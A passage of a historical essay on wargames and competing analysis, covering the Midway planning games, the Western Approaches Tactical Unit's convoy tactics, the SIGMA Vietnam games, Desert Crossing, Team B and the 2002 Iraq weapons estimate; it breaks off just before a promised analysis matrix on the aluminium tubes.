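The real failure concerned a question raised during play: what would Nagumo do if American carriers attacked him while his aircraft were over Midway? Rubel, relying on Fuchida's book, says the planners seem to have ignored it. Prange's version is more specific and makes it harder to blame Ugaki. In it, Ugaki himself raised the concern about American carriers, and Genda answered with a boast about brushing them off with an armoured sleeve. Prange attributes this account to Genda himself, who had little reason to invent an answer that made him look foolish, so the evidence for this part of the episode does not come from Fuchida alone.

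The possibility that American carriers would be waiting near Midway also matters more than the dice. Target practice could have shown how often a level bomber hits a moving ship. But Nimitz would decide where the carriers went, and the game was the staff's chance to see how the plan would cope if they were waiting. Peter Perla reached a similar verdict in *The Art of Wargaming*. In a passage that Stumptner reproduced in an online discussion in 1991, Perla attributes the failure to "ignoring the questions and issues raised by the play", not to changing a few die rolls.

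The Japanese largely ignored the results of their Midway wargames, but Nagumo did receive orders afterward to keep half of his torpedo bombers armed for use against ships. The staff then held a second round, which ended on 25 May, and this time the American carriers came out. The Japanese sank both but lost one carrier and had two more damaged. Nobody seems to have overruled that result, although such losses would have wrecked the timetable for the rest of 1942. Some officers pointed out that Yamamoto's battleships would be too far behind to help Nagumo. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway* (2009) adds that the round exposed a gap in the planned air searches, south of the line between Hawaii and Midway. Nagumo's staff assured Yamamoto that they could handle whatever happened, and the carriers sailed on 27 May.

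Closing that gap would probably not have saved the Japanese, because the American carriers were waiting north-east of Midway. Rubel's minimum remedy is a heavier search of that sector, which would have required a few more aircraft. The other remedy was to follow the order about the torpedo bombers, a precaution against an ambush the fleet did not expect. On the morning of 4 June, Nagumo had found no American ships and had his reserve aircraft rearmed to bomb Midway again, abandoning that precaution.

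### A linoleum floor in Liverpool

The Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit (WATU) in January 1942 to find ways of protecting Atlantic convoys from German submarines. It worked in Derby House, the Liverpool headquarters of Admiral Sir Percy Noble, who was responsible for the convoys' safety. Its head, Commander Gilbert Roberts, had left active service with tuberculosis. According to Historic UK's *Wrens, Wargames and the Battle of the Atlantic*, two other retired naval officers helped him, and he recruited the rest of his staff from the Women's Royal Naval Service, the Wrens, because most naval staff were at sea. The first Wren officers were Elizabeth Drake, Jane Howes, Jean Laidlaw and Nan Wailes. The University of Liverpool's *Heroic Women Secret Naval Veterans of Liverpool Right Under Your Nose* reports that Roberts was disappointed to be given a team made up mostly of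 young women, but he soon had reason to change his mind.

The unit painted squares on a linoleum floor to represent the ocean, and the Wrens moved model ships across it. Players commanding the escorts stood behind screens with narrow openings, so they saw roughly what a captain would see from his bridge at night. They wrote down their orders, and the Wrens plotted the results. The Naval Historical Society of Australia describes the unit's later plotting table, which had room for 24 players.

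Roberts first tried to work out how U-boats were torpedoing ships in the middle of convoys at night and getting away. Escort commanders generally assumed that the U-boats fired from outside the convoy, so in one of their drills the escorts raced outwards, firing illuminating shells.

Rough arithmetic shows why the assumption was wrong. In a convoy of nine columns a thousand yards apart, the middle column is 4,000 yards from either edge. If the escorts patrol another 4,000 yards out, a U-boat beyond them has to fire across 8,000 yards to hit a ship in the middle, but the standard German electric torpedo ran for only about 5,500. The torpedo would also have to pass four other columns without hitting anything.

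When Roberts and the Wrens played through reported attacks on the floor, they found that a U-boat could produce the losses convoys had suffered only from inside the convoy. It came up from astern on the surface, where the escorts' underwater detection gear was of little use, and slipped in between the columns. It fired at close range, then dived and let the convoy pass over it while the escorts sped off in the wrong direction.

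The team reset the game and looked for a counter. Sky History's *U-Boat War Gamers* describes the manoeuvre they devised, in which the escorts moved to the rear of the convoy to catch the U-boat as it surfaced. The escorts searched in triangular sweeps over the water where it was likely to be hiding. Laidlaw named the manoeuvre "Raspberry", after the rude noise she wanted to make at Hitler.

Noble had not expected much from the unit, but he adopted Raspberry after seeing a demonstration, and the navy passed it to officers at sea. WATU then turned its game into a course. It trained more than 5,000 officers during the war, according to *Women winning battles*, an article from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. Later manoeuvres included Pineapple, Beta Search and Step Aside. Admiral Sir Max Horton, a former submariner who replaced Noble in November 1942, visited and played the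 U-boat commander. Janet Okell, a young Wren, played the escorts and won all five games. The story is neat enough to deserve the same caution as the one about Ugaki's dice.

### How much did Raspberry achieve?

Germany lost about twenty U-boats in the first half of 1942 and more than sixty in the second. Sky History credits the Wrens' tactics alone for a sharp rise in sinkings by the middle of the year, but aircraft sank a large share of the U-boats, and the Wrens' Raspberry manoeuvre was for ships.

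U-boats sank more merchant tonnage in 1942 than in any other year of the war, and more in November than in any other month. These losses do not show that Raspberry failed, because many of the ships sunk in the first half of the year were sailing alone off the American coast, where no escort manoeuvre could have helped them.

The Battle of the Atlantic turned in May 1943, when Germany lost about forty U-boats and withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic convoy routes. Sky History presents the battle around Convoy ONS 5 that month as a complete vindication of WATU. The convoy had 43 ships and lost about a dozen, while the Allies sank at least six U-boats. On the Germans' worst night, fog hid the escorts from the U-boats, which the escorts could still find by radar. By then the Allies also had more escorts, small aircraft carriers with some convoys, long-range bombers over the mid-Atlantic,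 and decoded German signals.

WATU can reasonably take credit for working out where an attacking U-boat was likely to be, and for a drill that ships could begin on a one-word radio signal. Both should have helped, but nobody knows how many merchant ships they saved. It may be impossible to find out, because the navy taught the methods to as many escort officers as it could and kept no untrained group for comparison.

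### What each admiral stood to lose

Yamamoto had pushed the Midway plan through a reluctant Naval General Staff in April. By the time the commanders met aboard the *Yamato*, he had a fleet to assemble, a sailing date weeks away and later operations that depended on Midway. Taking the carrier question seriously would have meant giving up on surprise, and Rubel notes that there was no time to start again. Noble had much less at stake, because Raspberry needed no new ships, did not conflict with any of his own plans, and could be dropped by signal if it did not work.

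Noble could also find out quickly whether the games were right, because convoys were always at sea and escort commanders came back to Liverpool with fresh reports of attacks. Roberts's question was easier too, since he was explaining attacks that had already happened and could check his answer against the records. Yamamoto's staff were guessing about a battle that would happen once, and they got their answer ten days after the second round of games ended, too late to use it.

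The Japanese navy could learn from a wargame when it was freer to change its plans. According to CIMSEC, a maritime-security think tank, planners altered parts of the attack on Pearl Harbor as a result of wargames. They played those games in September 1941, three months before the attack and before the Naval General Staff had approved it.

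## American wargames on Vietnam (1964) and Iraq (1999)

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers were considering whether to bomb North Vietnam. Communist guerrillas, the Viet Cong, were gaining ground in South Vietnam, where two coups in three months had left a weak government. Walt Rostow, head of policy planning at the State Department, argued that a credible threat to North Vietnam's factories would make its leaders call off the guerrillas. The Pentagon tested this idea in two wargames that year, and in both North Vietnam continued the war despite the bombing.

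Analysts had already reached the same answer without a game. In March, Robert Johnson of the State Department spent about two weeks studying Rostow's proposal with intelligence officers from State, Defense and the CIA. They concluded that Hanoi cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about having factories, and would escalate if the United States did. Ford, a CIA officer who worked on Vietnam at the time, writes in his memoir *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that their report had no impact.

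### SIGMA I, April 1964

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's Joint War Games Agency ran a series of games on South-East Asia, called SIGMA, between 1962 and 1967. SIGMA I-64 lasted from 6 to 9 April 1964. The archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about fifteen players, two moves and free adjudication, in which umpires relied on their own judgement. Most players were officers ranked from lieutenant colonel to brigadier general, or civilians of similar rank.

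The American team bombed the North, and Hanoi's team sent more troops south. In the end, the Americans had to choose between widening the war, which risked bringing in China, and backing down, which would damage their prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, reviewed the game on its last day and "furiously charged" that somebody had rigged it.

Ford had the opposite complaint. He and another CIA player wrote to the agency's director, John McCone, that too many players had assumed that attacks on the North would weaken the Viet Cong, who drew most of their strength from the South. They also thought the game understated how much opposition the war would arouse at home. Ford knew of no reaction to the memo.

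### SIGMA II, September 1964

The Joint Chiefs then repeated the exercise with much more senior players. The American players were McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; and LeMay and McCone. Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, played Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. The Los Angeles Times article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985) puts Wheeler in charge of the North Vietnamese and calls him chief of staff of the Army, a job he had left in July. His successor in that job, General Harold K. Johnson, played on the enemy side, so the newspaper probably confused the two men.

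Each side had an action team, which worked out options, and a senior policy team, which chose among them. The senior players met three times between 10 and 17 September, under a control group. A real coup attempt in Saigon interrupted Bundy's part in the game.

The scenario began on 12 April 1965. By then, three brigades of North Vietnamese regulars had entered the South, the Viet Cong had 40,000 men, and the president had sent US Marines to Da Nang. The American players ordered a partial mobilisation, sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam and three more divisions to Thailand, and began an air offensive. The umpires credited them with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the game's original list. Hanoi's players avoided a direct fight and instead shelled American airfields, worked to undermine the government in Saigon, and publicised the damage from the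 air raids.

In the second session the American players mined Haiphong harbour and bombed bridges, cement works and the North's only machine-tool factory, but troops kept moving south. By the end the players were planning landings in North Vietnam and attacks on China, and arguing about whether to use nuclear weapons there. They had run out of targets in the North without getting any closer to winning in the South. North Vietnam's economy consisted largely of villages that could feed themselves, and factories mattered less to it than Rostow had supposed.

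### What Johnson's advisers did with the result

The usual account is that officials ignored the games. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, the CIA's history of the period, Ford likewise describes them planning to bomb the North as if neither game had taken place. He found only one sign of high-level interest in SIGMA I. A few weeks after the game, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why officials were considering air strikes when a wargame had just shown that air strikes did not work, and Rusk apparently never answered.

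The administration had largely decided what to do before the senior players began the game, as Yamamoto had before Midway. According to Ford, participants in a White House meeting on 7 September 1964 agreed that air attacks on the North were "inevitable", probably early in 1965. Officials still disagreed about timing, because Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted a steadier government in Saigon first.

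On 5 October Ball sent Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy a long memorandum questioning the policy. According to the State Department's *370. Editorial Note*, officials did not formally discuss it until 7 November, as part of the work of a new group under Bundy's brother William. By then Johnson had asked for recommendations on how to expand the war, rather than on whether to expand it. The United States began sustained bombing early in 1965, and Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March.

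Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* that officials brought up the games in discussions at the State Department and the National Security Council, but say they have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the president. The games' critics seem to have been more vocal than their defenders. LeMay thought the umpires gave air power too little weight. McNamara thought the players made too much of human emotion and too little of rational calculation about damage. Bundy found the conclusions "too harsh", according to a passage by the historian and general H. R. McMaster in the blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009).

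LeMay's complaint is weak for SIGMA II, because the umpires gave the bombers every target on the list. A better argument for him is that the American players escalated in steps, whereas he wanted sixteen days of heavy attacks from the start. McCone also believed only a sudden, large campaign would have the necessary shock effect. Nobody appears to have replayed the game with such a campaign.

McNamara's objection is harder to dismiss, because American officials were playing both sides. Rowen could hold out for as long as he liked because he was not actually being bombed. His refusal to give in reflected an informed opinion about Hanoi, but other informed people disagreed. Three weeks after SIGMA II, the US intelligence agencies estimated that gradually increasing air attacks would probably make Hanoi suspend its military attacks in the South for a while. Only the State Department's intelligence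 bureau dissented, predicting more attacks. General Bruce Palmer, who later studied the agencies' record on Vietnam, called the majority view "dead wrong", but it was the view of agencies that had sent players to both games.

It is unclear whether the games changed McCone's view of bombing. Schneider and Ganz list him among the players who lost confidence in it because of the games. His former assistant told the CIA's historian that McCone attended one session of SIGMA II out of "innate snobbery" and hated all wargames. In April 1965 he was still criticising the air campaign for being too small.

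Some of President Johnson's advisers may have believed the result and gone ahead anyway. Robert Johnson admitted to the Los Angeles Times that his own study group had been unable to suggest a better strategy, and said that policymakers "felt that they had no alternative". The historian Mark Moyar made a similar argument at a Hoover Institution event in 2024, saying that the president expected the war to be awful but thought that if he lost South Vietnam, communists would take over the rest of Asia. Someone who believes that can rationally choose a plan with poor odds. But the CIA's Board of National Estimates had cast doubt on that belief in June 1964, when it told the White House that no other country in the region was likely to fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia. The administration had made the opposite assumption official policy in March, before it asked for the board's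 view.

### Desert Crossing, June 1999

General Anthony Zinni, a Marine, was responsible for American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command when the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998. He realised afterwards that he had a plan to defeat Saddam Hussein's army but none to rebuild the country. He commissioned an exercise called Desert Crossing, which the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton produced, according to *Desert Crossing* (2007).

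More than seventy people took part from 28 to 30 June 1999, from the State and Defense Departments, the National Security Council, the CIA and elsewhere. The Hoover Institution's archive describes it as a seminar in which Central Command briefed a draft plan and the participants discussed it. Newspapers later called it a wargame, but the archive's description, which mentions no opposing side, suggests something closer to a table-top discussion.

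Strother (2006), in *Post-Saddam Iraq*, introduces the declassified after-action report on the 1999 game for the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained the documents. The participants considered a "most likely" case and a "worst case". They expected rival groups to compete for power once Saddam was gone, and thought Iraq might break up along religious or ethnic lines, which could draw in aggressive neighbours. They thought secure borders and public order might not be enough if Iraqis saw their new government as weak or as a tool of foreigners. Some groups of participants expected a period of killing while factions eliminated their enemies. The participants considered democracy unfeasible, but thought a pluralistic government that included nationalist leaders might work. They saw that the Americans would have trouble leaving, because the countries involved would want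 different things for Iraq.

Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, largely because he expected security to be the first problem and wanted enough soldiers to flood the towns and villages. Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld approved 240,000 fewer for the 2003 invasion. When the documents came out, Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, told the Associated Press, in remarks carried by CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems*, that the exercise suggested Iraq would have become a failed state even with 400,000 troops. A discussion of one plan cannot show this. To learn what difference the extra 240,000 soldiers made, Central Command would at least have needed a second group to work through the same occupation without them.

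After the seminar, Zinni asked the State Department, the Commerce Department and the government's disaster-relief office to take on parts of a reconstruction plan. By his account, none of them was interested. He retired in 2000, and General Tommy Franks took over. Franks's first version of the invasion plan still had 385,000 troops, but Rumsfeld insisted on far fewer.

Zinni told an audience in 2004 that, as the war approached, he called his old headquarters and told them to revisit Desert Crossing. They replied, "What's that? Never heard of it," and added that the Pentagon was doing all the planning for the occupation. But Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, has said that planners did consider the exercise's conclusions and rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions, while Central Command wanted one, with some light infantry. The accounts could both be true if Zinni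 spoke to someone who had arrived recently. They describe different failures. Better record-keeping would help if the headquarters had lost the report, but planners who had read it and disagreed would need a better argument.

Zinni also had a stake in the story. He publicly opposed the invasion in 2002, and as commander he had believed that the United States could contain Saddam, according to *Chapter One* of his memoir with Tom Clancy. His account has more support than Fuchida's account of Midway, because the after-action report dates from 1999 and is public, but his word is the only evidence for the phone call.

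### Were the games prescient?

Schneider and Ganz call the SIGMA findings "remarkably prescient", and the CIA's history highlights one example. In SIGMA II, the president sent a Marine force to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real Marines landed. Ford attributes the decision to the officer playing the president. But the players' first move came on 12 April 1965 in the game's calendar, and Thomas Allen's more detailed account in *War Games* (1987) places the Marines in the background that the game's staff wrote beforehand. If so, the match came from people in the Pentagon who knew the contingency plans and guessed well when the president would use them, rather than from playing the game.

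McMaster writes that "the game" ended after five years of fighting, with 500,000 American troops in South Vietnam. This also fits SIGMA II poorly, because that game's last dated battle took place on 24 May 1965, six weeks after the start. The figure may come from SIGMA I, if one of its two moves covered several years, or from a projection in a critique. Until someone traces it to a page of a final report, it is weak evidence of foresight.

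A game also produces dozens of events, and people remember the ones that came true. Here are six from SIGMA II:

| In the game | In the war |
|---|---|
| Marines go to Da Nang on 26 February 1965 | They landed on 8 March 1965 |
| Heavy bombing fails to stop troops moving south | It failed |
| General Khanh is still in power in Saigon in April 1965 | Other generals forced him out in February |
| The president orders a partial mobilisation | Johnson decided against calling up the reserves |
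| The United States mines Haiphong in spring 1965 | It did so in 1972 |
| The American side turns to attacking China | It never did |

Two out of six is an unfair score, because a different choice of six items could produce five matches or none. The second row also matters far more than the others, because it concerned the assumption on which the whole bombing policy depended, and the players got it right. Several of the misses are choices by the American team, which was not trying to forecast anything, so its choices that matched Johnson's later decisions should not count as forecasts either.

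Choosing which games to discuss raises the same problem. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* says that the Pentagon usually held three or four senior-level games a year, which would make about twenty between 1962 and 1967. If each had a one-in-ten chance of closely resembling later events by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Few people now discuss BETA I and II, the two 1967 games about missile defences, or SIGMA I-66, whose scenario had a famine-stricken North Vietnam agreeing to scale down the war.

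The best reply to this argument is that SIGMA succeeded more than once. Schneider and Ganz found much the same warning throughout the series, starting in 1962, when the players representing Hanoi said they meant to win even if it took years, and luck is a poor explanation for that consistency. But the games were not independent tests, because the same agency ran them and drew its players from the same departments, which relied on much of the same intelligence. If those officials had been wrong about Hanoi, they would probably have been wrong in every game.

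Desert Crossing has a different weakness: its findings are hard to prove wrong. Strother's summary contains many predictions of what "may" or "could" happen, and neither outcome would disprove a warning that Iraq may fragment. One of the firmer statements was a consensus that the United States would not intervene without coalition support, except in dire circumstances such as the use of weapons of mass destruction or a humanitarian catastrophe. In 2003 the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. British, Australian and Polish troops took part, but France and Germany opposed the invasion, so whether the participants were wrong depends on how many allies count as a coalition.

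The warnings were still useful. Rowen's refusal to give in showed that Hanoi could plausibly keep fighting after losing its factories, and an official who wanted to bomb them should have had an answer to that. Desert Crossing raised a similar problem for anyone planning to occupy Iraq with 160,000 troops. Neither exercise could show how likely its outcome was. At the Hoover event, Schneider herself warned against judging games by whether they had predicted the future.

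### A record that could measure foresight

To find out whether wargames improve forecasts, researchers would first need a complete list of the games, including those with uninteresting or embarrassing results. For each game, the staff would have to separate what they wrote into the scenario from what happened in play. The players would then turn the result into dated predictions that could prove false, each with a probability. "Bombing may not work" is too vague to test, but players could give an 80 per cent probability that if the United States bombs the North for six months, more troops will move south than do now.

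The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the players gave 80 per cent to the statement about troops and it came true, they would score (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If they also gave a 60 per cent chance that Chinese infantry would fight Americans by the end of 1966, which did not happen, they would score 0.36 on that forecast. Their average would be 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50 per cent to everything.

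To tell whether playing the games improved the officials' predictions, their score would have to be compared with that of similar officials who had read the same intelligence but had not played. Robert Johnson's group reached the main conclusion of both SIGMA games in writing, without playing a game, so the games may not have made that conclusion any more accurate. Experimenters have since measured how well role-players predict real decisions, but there are no such scores for the Pentagon's games of the 1960s.

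Even perfect records could not show whether every forecast was right, because many of the most useful forecasts depend on a choice that leaders may never make. The forecast about six months of bombing could be tested once Johnson ordered the bombing, but a forecast about LeMay's sixteen days could not have been, because Johnson chose to escalate gradually instead.

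## Competing analysis in US intelligence: Team B and Iraq's weapons

One way to avoid the SIGMA games' reliance on like-minded officials is to give the evidence to people who start with different beliefs. In 1976 the US government let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, read the intelligence agencies' secret files on Soviet nuclear forces and write a rival assessment.

The official account was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the president the agencies' joint judgement on a question. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought that successive NIEs had underrated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, asked President Gerald Ford to order a "competitive analysis". William Colby, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies as Director of Central Intelligence, suggested that the board first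 examine an estimate already in preparation. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated its request in April 1976, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). George H. W. Bush, who had by then succeeded Colby, agreed.

### Three panels

Team B consisted of three panels. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, lists their subjects as the accuracy of Soviet missiles, the threat Soviet air defences posed to American bombers, and the Soviet Union's strategic objectives. Most writers who mention Team B mean the third panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, attended the meeting on 18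 August, and that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator.

Members of the advisory board, who had asked for the exercise because they disagreed with the estimates, helped choose the panels. The brief for Pipes's panel was also one-sided. According to a declassified CIA memorandum, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the panel's task was to find out whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet aims than the official one. Nobody appointed a panel to ask whether the data could support a less threatening view.

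Pipes's panel reported on 1 December 1976, and the agencies issued their own estimate on 21 December. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union meant to overtake the United States in nuclear arms and was building forces that could fight, survive and win a nuclear war. It accused the official analysts of mirroring, which meant assuming that Soviet leaders shared the belief behind American strategy that neither side could win such a war. The panel also complained that analysts studied each Soviet weapon in isolation, according to extracts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025).

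Both sides worked from the same evidence, so their disagreement showed how much each conclusion depended on assumptions. That was useful, but asking a team only whether data *could* support a conclusion sets a low standard, because ambiguous data can support several.

The two technical panels did better than the one on Soviet aims. The Senate committee found that they had argued productively with the agencies' analysts and made a constructive contribution. They dealt with questions of fact, such as missile accuracy. There was much less give-and-take over Soviet aims, and the agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate eminent outsiders. Robert Johnson's study group had judged Hanoi's aims correctly in 1964, so Paul Warnke, who later directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, went too far in saying it should have been obvious that independent analysis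 of Soviet objectives could not produce useful results. But Johnson's group, unlike Team B, had not been chosen for disagreeing with an earlier estimate.

### Was the exercise rigged?

The committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the panel on objectives. If so, a president could learn little from the panel's alarm without studying its arguments, because its members would probably have been alarmed whatever the files contained. The committee also complained that the panel spent much of its effort attacking far older estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

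Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that it made sense to appoint people who had disagreed with past estimates because the panel was supposed to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He compared it with a hypothetical Team B in 1962 of analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that the NIEs had repeatedly been wrong in the same direction. By his account, they had predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it would not greatly exceed that number, and the Soviet Union had done both. Dissent within the agencies had mostly been confined to footnotes.

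Senator Gary Hart replied that the official side already included hawks. The Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department, and every agency could record a dissent. He considered the exercise a cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

Details leaked to the press on several occasions, against the instructions of both Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne. A *New York Times* article on 26 December carried the claim that Team B had turned the official estimate around by 180 degrees. The committee called this incorrect, and never established who leaked the details. The underlying reports were still secret, so newspaper readers could not check Team B's evidence. Bush, who had approved the exercise, later concluded that the approach "lends itself to manipulation for purposes other than estimative accuracy",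 according to the reference article *Team B*.

### Which claims held up

The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. His objection was reasonable, but in 1978 it was too early to tell which side was right.

Many of Team B's claims about Soviet weapons were wrong or unsupported. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the navy might have deployed one. Anne Hessing Cahn, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1977 to 1980, said that when Team B's specific allegations about weapons systems were examined one by one, "they were all wrong".

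The criticism of earlier estimates was sounder, because the Soviet Union built more land-based missiles than the United States after NIEs had predicted otherwise. The claim about Soviet aims is harder to judge. As Wallop pointed out, Soviet military writers did treat nuclear war as something one side could win. But officers in most countries write about how to win wars, so the Soviet texts are weak evidence of what the political leaders were willing to risk.

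Team B's defenders can fairly say that the agencies needed a challenge. A second outside panel, with members who thought the NIEs overstated the Soviet threat, would have made the exercise a better test. The agencies would have had to explain why they rejected each view, and a single dissent would have been harder to present as the truth that officials had missed.

### Nineteen days in 2002

In September 2002 several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons before Congress voted on whether to authorise war. An NIE usually takes three to six months. Work on this one began on 12 September, and the agency heads approved it on 1 October. Analysts from the agencies met once, for a day, to discuss the draft. The National Intelligence Council, which manages NIEs, skipped the usual review by outside experts. Its vice chairman later said the experts would only have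 formed "an amen chorus".

The agencies stated in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including perhaps 500 tonnes of chemical agent, and that if left unchecked it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion, American investigators found no chemical or biological stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the mistake. Its *Case Study* is the fullest account of how analysts reached the nuclear judgement.

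That judgement depended heavily on Iraq's attempt to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the agencies learned of in March 2001. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be bodies for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the recognised authority on conventional weapons, considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

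Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because of reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The other agencies gave those reports little weight, and the reporting about Niger was later traced to forged documents. Only State rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though it still believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort. The Air Force also dissented, arguing that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance and not for spreading germs. None of the three denied that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

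### Where a reader would find the dissents

A busy official could easily miss how serious the disagreement was. In the key judgements, Energy's view appears in brackets after the statement that most agencies found the evidence of a nuclear programme "compelling". The Air Force's view is one item in a list about missiles and drones. State's view appears in a separate passage at the end, although a note near the beginning points to it.

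The phrase "most agencies" was accurate, but it implied that each agency's opinion deserved equal weight. The agencies that sided with the CIA included the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite photographs. The Energy Department's opinion on whether a tube would work in a centrifuge deserved more weight than either of theirs.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the agencies did not mention the dissents by Energy, State and the Air Force in the public version, and wrote "most analysts" instead. The agencies also cut the words "we assess that" before the claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, which presented a judgement as a fact.

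### What the inquiries said about challenge

The Senate intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that the agencies believed so strongly in Iraqi weapons that nobody used the available methods for questioning that belief, such as red teams and devil's advocates. Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004) reports that the committee's investigators thought CIA managers should have argued the opposite case themselves and made their analysts listen to dissenters. The CIA had asked contractors to examine Iraq's aluminum tubes, but it gave them only its own information, and they finished in a day without questioning any other agency. The committee considered this review an example of groupthink.

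The Silberman-Robb commission found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof. CIA nuclear analysts told the commission that only a reliable, well-placed source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, they took this as a cover story. Team B had reasoned in much the same way about the submarine detector, for which it found no evidence.

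A second team with the same files might not have caught every error, because some of the files were misleading. Satellites photographed suspected Iraqi weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001. Analysts did not know this, so when they saw more activity in the pictures, they inferred that Iraq was doing more. Almost all the intelligence on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. One senior analyst had been coming to think that Iraq had few chemical weapons until Curveball's reports on germ weapons changed his mind. A rival team would have needed to reread the intelligence and also question the people who collected it.

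The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and lied to inspectors. It doubted that even a source close to Saddam Hussein would have removed all suspicion. A proper challenge in 2002 would therefore probably have led analysts to a much less confident estimate, rather than a correct one. The lower confidence would still have mattered to a senator deciding how to vote.

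The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. But some told the commission that the approaching war had pushed them towards worst-case assumptions, because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. They did not explain this reasoning in the estimate.

### Offices, laws and standards

George Tenet, the CIA's director, set up the agency's Red Cell in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members write short papers that start from unlikely or unwelcome premises. In a February 2010 paper, which WikiLeaks published, they asked what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The Red Cell had existed for a year when the agencies wrote the Iraq estimate, but that did not ensure that anyone challenged the estimate's most important assumption.

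Congress tried to make such challenges routine through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The law required the new Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis "as appropriate", a phrase that leaves them considerable discretion. The commission welcomed the law but also recommended openly contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome". It said these groups must not argue only for a harder line, which it considered the flaw in Team B. It also warned that separate groups were at best a partial solution, because analysts needed to consider other explanations while still forming a view.

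Intelligence Community Directive 203 applies that idea to everyday work. ODNI first issued it in 2007, and the current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015). The fourth of its nine tradecraft standards requires analysts to identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses and list signs that would make each more or less likely. The directive also defines words of probability numerically, so that "probably" now means 55 to 80 per cent. If that definition had applied in 2002, readers of that year's estimate would have had some idea how likely the agencies thought an Iraqi bomb was.

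The directive is still in force in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists listed the January 2015 version in July, and later amendments require annual training and strengthen the independence of the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias. Analysts must bring significant disagreements between agencies to the reader's attention, but the directive does not specify how prominently, so the Energy Department's bracketed sentence might well have satisfied it. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* criticizes the directive for placing relevance to decision-makers only fifth among its nine standards.

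### A matrix for the aluminium tubes

The CIA manual *A Tradecraft Primer* describes techniques for avoiding this kind of mistake, including devil's advocacy and a "Team A/Team B" exercise, in which two groups argue from opposing assumptions. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then considers whether each piece of evidence would be surprising if each explanation were true. The analyst tries to eliminate explanations rather than prove a favourite. The manual's example compares four hypotheses about the group that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995, including that it was an eccentric cult and that it was a political movement.

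The matrix below compares explanations for the Iraqi tubes, using evidence the agencies had or could have had in 2002. "Conflicts" means the item would be surprising if that explanation were true.

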